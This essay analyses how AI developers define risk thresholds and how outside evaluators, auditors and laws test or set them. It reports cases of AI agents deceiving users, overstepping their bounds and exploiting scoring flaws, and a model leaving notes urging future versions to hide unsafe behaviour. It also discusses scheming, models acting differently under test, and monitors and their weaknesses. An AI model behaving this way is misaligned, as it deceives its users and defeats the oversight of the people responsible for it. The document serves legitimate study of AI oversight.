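OpenAI's November 2025 account of external testing divides the work into independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and probing by subject experts. For GPT-5, independent evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory work, and offensive hacking. Outside teams chose their own methods, and OpenAI gave some of them access to the model's written reasoning or to versions with fewer safeguards. In the method reviews, such as the one for gpt-oss, outsiders could recommend changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt.

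For the expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that would answer any request. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI chose that question and collected the answers through surveys. It used the exercise to test its claims about uplift to novices, so a specialist who thought skilled teams were the greater danger was answering a question designed around novices.

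The May 2026 playbook is mostly about measurement, and it leaves evaluators choices that can greatly change a result. OpenAI asks them to state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards, and to choose a harness and a budget that suit that purpose. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. Evaluators must also decide which successes to count. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 once reviewers excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

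OpenAI still sets some of the terms. It asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool. In tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK institute found one method of attack that worked on every malicious request it tried, but OpenAI had supplied the requests. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and none of its three types of claim is about whether a threshold is in the right place.

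Anthropic's current policy gives outsiders a broader role, on paper. Under it, external reviewers read the company's periodic Risk Reports almost unredacted and publish their views on the reasoning, the overall level of risk, and any key claims they dispute. A reviewer could therefore accept that a model is below a threshold and still object that it is too dangerous. But Anthropic calls the practice an experiment. It requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and redacts important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, asks for one.

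### When the author moves the threshold

The main objection to developers writing their own definitions is that developers can change the definitions when a model comes close to counting as risky or a commitment becomes burdensome. An outside evaluator's result may then no longer mean what it did, even if the evaluator did everything correctly.

A company can loosen its safety rules by no longer tracking a kind of harm, by raising the level of ability it counts as dangerous, or by keeping that level but weakening what it promised to do when a model reached it. Only the second literally moves the threshold, but the others can have the same effect on a release decision.

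In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, mostly changing which capabilities it tracked. The original framework had thresholds for persuasion. Its Critical level, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content powerful enough to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their nature or interests. The new framework has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them call for solutions across society. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

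Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal of mass manipulation in its headline. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with milder forms of persuasion, but he argued that it could not cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also thought OpenAI had missed the purpose of a preparedness framework, writing, "You need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems." This criticism is fair. OpenAI could have put persuasion on its research list, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats, for which it cited classified information and the scarcity of the necessary materials. It also published the criteria and the exclusion of persuasion together, so nobody outside could have tested the criteria before OpenAI used them.

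The same revision allows OpenAI to relax the requirements that follow from a threshold if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

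Unlike critics who thought the new framework was weaker, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". The author liked its structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The author also worried about where OpenAI had set the cyber thresholds. In OpenAI's table of requirements, only the cyber category calls for safeguards against a misaligned model at the High level, so setting the High cyber threshold too high would delay those protections as well.

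Anthropic's second policy, from October 2024, demoted the replication threshold and also relaxed two rules that the company had failed to follow. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. The old policy had also called for tests with a sixfold safety margin, so that they would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and it replaced the figure with a more general requirement.

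Anthropic said it made both changes because the deadline had encouraged rushed testing and nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the public knows about the lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. But Anthropic itself judged whether the rule or the company was at fault, when an outside body could have done so.

Anthropic made a larger change to its promises in version 3.0 of its policy, dated February 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic had described the previous version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" protective measures would keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

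Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some firm commitments to delay. If it has a model past its AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where a promise to delay would hurt Anthropic most.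 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic publishes many of its new goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, although the company says falling short would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one of them in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that found weaknesses in its bioweapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal was demanding and had a clear point of comparison, but Anthropic both set it and graded the result.

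In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defended the change and took significant responsibility for it. He had argued for it inside Anthropic for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and that Anthropic was to blame for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and had told the critic to hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's admission.

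The case for version 3.0 may be right, since a pause by one company might well achieve little if its rivals carried on. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the stronger promise, and outsiders who relied on that promise had no say in its withdrawal. Under the current rules, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

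Anthropic has changed its threshold for advanced weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially increase the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2026 the nearest equivalent was CB-2, which covers only novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made the most recent change, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

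It's hard to say whether this made the threshold stricter or looser. CB-2 applies to teams with millions of dollars, which brings in groups much smaller than a state. But replacing a rare specialist sounds harder than substantially helping a weapons programme, and nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have a threshold. An evaluator who had found a model below the 2025 threshold would have to reconsider the evidence before judging the model against CB-2. Evaluators can reduce the confusion by naming the version they used, and Anthropic helps by publishing marked-up copies of many of its revisions.

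OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is evidence on both sides. Its 2025 framework said that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI would also write that standard, so it controlled how long a halt would last. It had already said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify as Critical, and Constantin reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.

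OpenAI could have raised the threshold at this point to avoid the label, but two weeks later it put Astra at Critical. Its plain-language summary of the threshold was, if anything, slightly easier to meet than the 2025 wording, because it referred to "many well-protected systems" and left out the condition that the exploits be of all severity levels. The decision brought added requirements, including monitoring that Constantin says adds about 20% to computing needs. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic likewise said in a November 2026 filing that it had met its threshold for AI research speed (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Developers can move their thresholds, but these cases show that they don't always do so when a new model arrives.

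People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of common thresholds. This would reduce the disadvantage of taking more precautions than other companies, the problem Anthropic cited when it withdrew its promise to pause. It would also be harder for one company to change a common threshold on its own.

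OpenAI's preferred measure, used alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The result depends on the text used and on how a developer divides it into fragments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Even with a common threshold of this kind, each company would still report its own position relative to it.

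## Whether evaluators should test developers' claims or ask their own questions

Outside evaluators disagree about how to handle definitions that developers wrote. Some want a developer to state exactly what it believes about the safety of its models, so that they can try to disprove it. Others think developers' statements are too vague to be worth checking and would rather ask their own questions. The choice became pressing in September 2026, when the heads of several large developers promised to host embedded evaluators, outside evaluators whose staff work inside a company with access to its internal systems, documents or people.

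### Apollo Research's claim-based method

Testing developers' claims puts the burden of argument on the developer. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), most of them from Apollo Research and others from METR, Redwood Research and the UK government's institute, sketched how a developer could argue, with evidence, that its system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wanted regulators to make developers justify the assumptions behind their tests: that their threat models covered the important dangers, that their test tasks stood in well for the real ones, and that their testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody could yet justify many of these assumptions well.

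Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the approach to evaluators working inside a company. It addresses loss of control through scheming, which Apollo defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo describes what embedded evaluations should achieve and proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. It draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls its principles a minimal starting point. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

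A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplied the claims. Because people have used "scheming" for several different things, Apollo narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. It listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue developing frontier AI safely:

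1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims are the basis of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes both organisations' announcements, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026, and a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Each will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

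To test a claim, an evaluator has to work out what would contradict it. Evidence that models had earned higher rewards by deceiving the people or programs overseeing them would count against the claim about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will see results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, including the rewards and any available records of the model's reasoning. Apollo can also query versions of the model saved partway through training. UA.News adds that OpenAI had already published one worrying finding of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

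The claim about evaluations depends on how good the attempts to provoke subversion were. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI, which UA.News also mentions, showed that models may behave differently when they know somebody is testing them, so if a test finds no subversion, that could mean the model recognised the test.

One genuine attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but confirming the claim is very hard. If an evaluator who would recognise any attempt reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds none, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 record in 1,000 contains an attempt. If the company has a million records, as many as a thousand could still contain one. A company's monitors can search far more records than a person can read, but finding no attempts proves little if the monitors miss subversive reasoning, which is why the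 claim about detection is so important.

The wording of the claims has also changed slightly. In Apollo's October version, testing should suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning. In the pilot announcement, evaluations "do not elicit subversion" and the reasoning "would be detectable". The announcement's claims are easier to satisfy, because a test can fail to elicit a propensity that exists, and reasoning can be detectable without anybody detecting it. The changes may only reflect loose summarising, and Apollo may test the stronger versions anyway, but it will need to make clear in its reports which versions it tested.

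Apollo published its list more than six weeks before OpenAI signed the agreement, so the evaluator drafted the claims and the developer agreed to have them assessed. Apollo therefore has more influence over the definition of a safe model than claim-testing might suggest. Apollo's role in drafting also explains why three of the claims concern training, internal use and monitoring, which a test of the finished model would largely miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company well before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo thinks that testing the final version could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

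### The standards behind "Frontier AI Auditing"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for each kind of risk, auditors with access to confidential information verify the company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and GovAI.

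They apply this to four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on AI. They reviewed the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and every entry outside these categories either did not involve frontier systems or did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out broader social changes, such as the gradual loss of human skills.

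The paper is best known for its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; remote access to versions of one system, with some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
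| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
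| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions on retraining models for dangerous capabilities | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at any of the four levels may compare the company with its claims, its policies, the law or best practice. A higher level means only that the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor checks most or all parts of the company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 the auditor checks every part that matters.

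The examples in the table draw on different standards, though. The one for AAL-2 checks whether the company followed a rule it wrote itself. Those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 refer to "agreed" limits without specifying who agreed to them. The AAL-1 example requires someone to decide how often a system must succeed before it "reliably" helps. A thorough audit could therefore establish almost beyond doubt that a company had obeyed a weak rule. Brundage and colleagues partly guard against this by saying auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's chosen approach. They also want a body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors.

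In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought the two highest levels might be possible during 2027. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain.

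### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, but thinks there is not yet enough for them to verify.

She starts by arguing that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. No one can confidently limit the risk even over the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly become much more capable by speeding up AI research.

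Cotra thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. To write them, people would need to know how large the risk is, what each company is doing about it, and how well those efforts work. Company claims do not provide this information, since in Cotra's view they are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

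She would therefore have outside evaluators form their own hypotheses about risk, work out how to test them, and find a variety of ways to gather evidence. They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. She expects this to help in three ways:

- Companies could learn from one another's methods in enough detail to try them. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such detail privately, and their published reports usually leave it out.
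- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. An evaluator that published only a verdict might be careless or too friendly to the company, and nobody outside would know.

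Cotra admits that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had an appendix on methods but did not include the prompts or code METR used. Readers also have to trust that an evaluator is not lying about what it saw.

The definitions in the companies' safety frameworks give Cotra considerable support. OpenAI never put a number on "meaningful" assistance to novices, and Anthropic has admitted that its threshold for AI research speed is hard to turn into a test. Apollo Research published its four claims six days after Cotra's article, and they are more precise than most of what she was criticising. Evidence could refute a statement that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use. But evaluators still have to decide what counts as an attempt and how strong a "strong" evaluation must be, so Apollo's list answers only part of her objection.

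### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already done an investigation of the kind Cotra describes. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, assessed the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with limited supervision. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this assessment the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development to date.

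METR's central question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is narrower and easier to test than loss of control in general, and it develops METR's old concern about models that copy themselves. It also makes the company the subject of the assessment. A developer that released nothing for six months could still face the risk from the agents its staff used every day. METR thinks periodic assessments of this kind are much more promising for misalignment than assessing each model at its public release.

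Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used and monitored agents in their own work. METR used this material to answer three questions.

METR first assessed what the agents could do, using four of its own benchmarks, two from others, eight open-ended challenges, and evidence about how people used agents in practice. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would have taken human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

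METR then asked whether agents would attempt something harmful. It drew part of its answer from *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its list of 44 cases in which an agent clearly and knowingly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies taking part in the assessment shared the other two anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so these cases arose while agents were doing other things.

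METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user asked for) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Above that, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it would resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

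In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived people, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any incident, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

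The collection is not a representative sample. METR chose its own 18 cases for their interest after a quick review turned up more than 100 instances of successful cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, a number that probably reflects how much Anthropic disclosed at least as much as how its models behaved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each tier, including seven from its own system card. METR also warns that companies may have missed or failed to report much worse incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives some reason to take that warning seriously. It reports that California's attorney general, in a November 2026 lawsuit, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. These are allegations, and the count may cover later months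 or use a looser definition than METR's.

The last question was whether the companies' safeguards would stop an attempt. The most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test its monitors. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

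METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

This conclusion is more useful than a statement that the agents were safe or dangerous, because it identifies what the company would have to do to stay in control. It also depends on the company doing it, since an agent that could not survive an active investigation could still survive if nobody noticed a reason to investigate.

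### Risks without claims and findings without commitments

METR's incidents show how an evaluator could confirm every claim and still miss a common problem. Apollo's claims concern subversion of the mechanisms that align and control AI systems. An agent that bypasses a safeguard to finish its task might count as subverting one of them, but an agent that falsely tells a user it has finished a task probably would not. OpenAI could therefore satisfy all four claims while its models regularly deceived their users. Apollo chose a narrow definition to make the claims testable, and this gap is one of the drawbacks.

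Some subjects go unchecked because no assessment covers them. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments in OpenAI's pilot checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Brundage and colleagues would also include this check in every audit. Apollo may be unable to pursue a problem it finds outside the agreed claims, because its access is limited to those claims and to particular models and periods.

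Even the standards that auditors can borrow have gaps. According to Brundage and colleagues, company policies only partly cover emergent social phenomena, and the Californian and New York laws do not cover them at all. An auditor who relied on those sources would have little basis for assessing a product that encouraged emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a false picture of the company. For example, a developer might truthfully claim that its best-known product is well controlled while giving an internal research model much broader permissions.

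Evaluators who choose their own questions avoid these gaps, but their findings may not match any promise that would force the developer to act. METR's most serious finding was evidence that agents could start a small rogue deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for self-replication, so this finding did not automatically require new safeguards. Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings is closer to METR's question, but Anthropic decides whether a finding from METR bears on it. METR's summary does not mention any decision about safeguards or release that followed from the report.

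Testing claims has only a modest advantage here. A refuted claim embarrasses the developer, which an unexpected finding may not, because the developer had asserted the opposite. But the pilot announcements that Mowshowitz quotes contain no promise that OpenAI will pause if one of the four claims is false. Apollo thinks a developer needs to be able to make all four claims to continue safely, but OpenAI has not accepted that as a rule.

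An evaluator who picks the question also influences the answer. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators choose how to frame both their questions and their findings, and that results at one level may not carry over to another. They cite an experiment in which METR found that developers using AI tools unexpectedly took longer to finish their work. A benchmark of the tools alone would have suggested something quite different. Similarly, METR's emphasis on rogue deployments led it to study stealth and resistance to shutdown, while a group worried mainly about biological weapons would have used the same access to run other tests.

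Cotra would presumably answer that readers can correct for an evaluator's judgment if they can see the evidence. This doesn't help with questions the evaluator never asked, because the evaluator collected no data on them for readers to reanalyse.

METR also depended on company claims more than the contrast between the two approaches implies. Its confidence in monitoring rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and it relied on the companies for information about internal use. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research has published a critique of reliability claims, in which an assessor infers that a model probably has no dangerous tendency because the assessment would have found one. The critique applies to both developers and METR. Anthropic made such a claim about its model Mythos Preview with only moderate confidence,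 and METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on similar reasoning while expressing more uncertainty. The critique's author thinks current assessments are less reliable than developers claim. If so, letting evaluators choose their own questions does not fix the problem, because both approaches depend on the same imperfect methods for detecting misalignment.

### Combining the approaches

In an article on assessments of training runs, Apollo Research argues that developers should have third parties either conduct their own analysis of the training or verify the developer's safety claims. An outside analysis might examine saved versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs. It could find a problem that the developer's claims did not cover, and the developer could then make a claim about that problem for evaluators to test on later models.

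OpenAI's pilot already combines the two approaches. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. If it finds that they miss an important kind of behaviour, that would weaken any claim that depends on the evaluations being strong, including the one Apollo is testing.

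Using several evaluators with different assignments can also limit the damage done by any one narrow assignment. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations across a range of priority risks and to let evaluators publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. A reader could then see whether evaluators who asked a different question also reached a favourable result.

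Findings from open investigation still need a way to affect decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for escalating concerns. It would start with the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators could investigate freely within those areas and escalate an unexpected finding even if it matched no threshold.

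A developer could turn an evaluator's conclusion into a claim of its own. METR found that agents in early 2026 could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation. The developer could state that this remained true of its current agents, define "significant size" and "active investigation", and have outsiders test the statement every few months. It would also have to say in advance what it would do when the statement stopped being true.

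## The case for definitions set by law and standards bodies

Evaluators can choose their own questions without deciding how much risk is acceptable. On one view, a public body should set that limit because the public bears the risk. A developer that sets its own limit decides how much danger to impose on strangers who cannot vote it out. The developer collects the revenue from its model, but if someone uses the model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have dealt with the company or had a chance to refuse the risk.

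Some people in the industry accept much of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks and called for democratically accountable standards instead. Competition strengthens the case for law, because a law could bind all developers at once. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its promise to pause because careless rivals might carry on. In CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, doubts that the leading developers will take strong enough measures unless governments step in.

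The argument is about who should choose the acceptable level of risk, and developers could still do much of the measuring. It has a gap because a national legislature represents only some of the people at risk, and a harm such as an epidemic would spread beyond the United States. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

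### Three legal designs

A developer's definition starts with a category of harm, followed by a threat model, a capability threshold, and an operational test. Legislators can set different parts of this sequence.

Lawmakers and standards bodies can define the harm itself, for example as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company then cannot decide that only thousands of deaths count as severe. But no evaluator can test a model directly for "more than 50 deaths", so somebody still has to choose the threat models and the tasks. Somebody also has to decide how likely the harm must be before the law applies.

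A second option is to list the risk domains that every developer must assess. This stops developers from dropping a domain they find inconvenient, but they can still comply while setting a very high threshold in each one.

Under the third design, each developer writes its own safety framework, the law obliges the developer to follow it, and an auditor checks that it did. The developer therefore still decides what counts as safe. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points, and another promises them only at 60 points. Both then release models that raise the rate by 40 points, without the safeguards. An auditor would find the first company in breach and the second compliant, although the models are equally dangerous. The law would penalize only the company with the stricter rule, which would give both companies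 a reason to write looser ones.

A law of this kind still has some value because it makes a company's promises legally binding and forces the company to publish definitions that outsiders can criticise. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under its first policy, an auditor could have reported the breach. But Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests, and a law that lets developers rewrite their frameworks would also have allowed that.

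### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53 combines the first design with the third. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States to regulate frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

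- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures measure severity, and the statute gives no figure for probability. A 1 in 100 chance of such an incident is surely material, but reasonable people could disagree about 1 in 100,000. In practice the developer decides, because the main duty on large developers is to publish and comply with a framework that includes their own capability thresholds. The statutory definition also hasn't replaced the companies' definitions. OpenAI still sets a much higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework than in the document it wrote for regulators.

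New York's RAISE Act started out closer to a pure harm definition. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of that harm, so a court could have found a release unlawful even if the developer's framework allowed it. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and replaced most of that text with provisions modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

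Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028, which makes it the clearest state example of the third design. An audit gives the public better evidence that a company kept its commitments, but the company still chooses what to commit to.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies mainly on a list of four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but by signing the code a few months later, it took on an obligation to assess manipulation. Signatories still define their own risk tiers and decide what they will accept at each.

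The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Evaluations under the Code must show internal validity, external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility, according to a footnote in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. An evaluator could meet all three requirements and still have to compare the result with a tier that the developer wrote.

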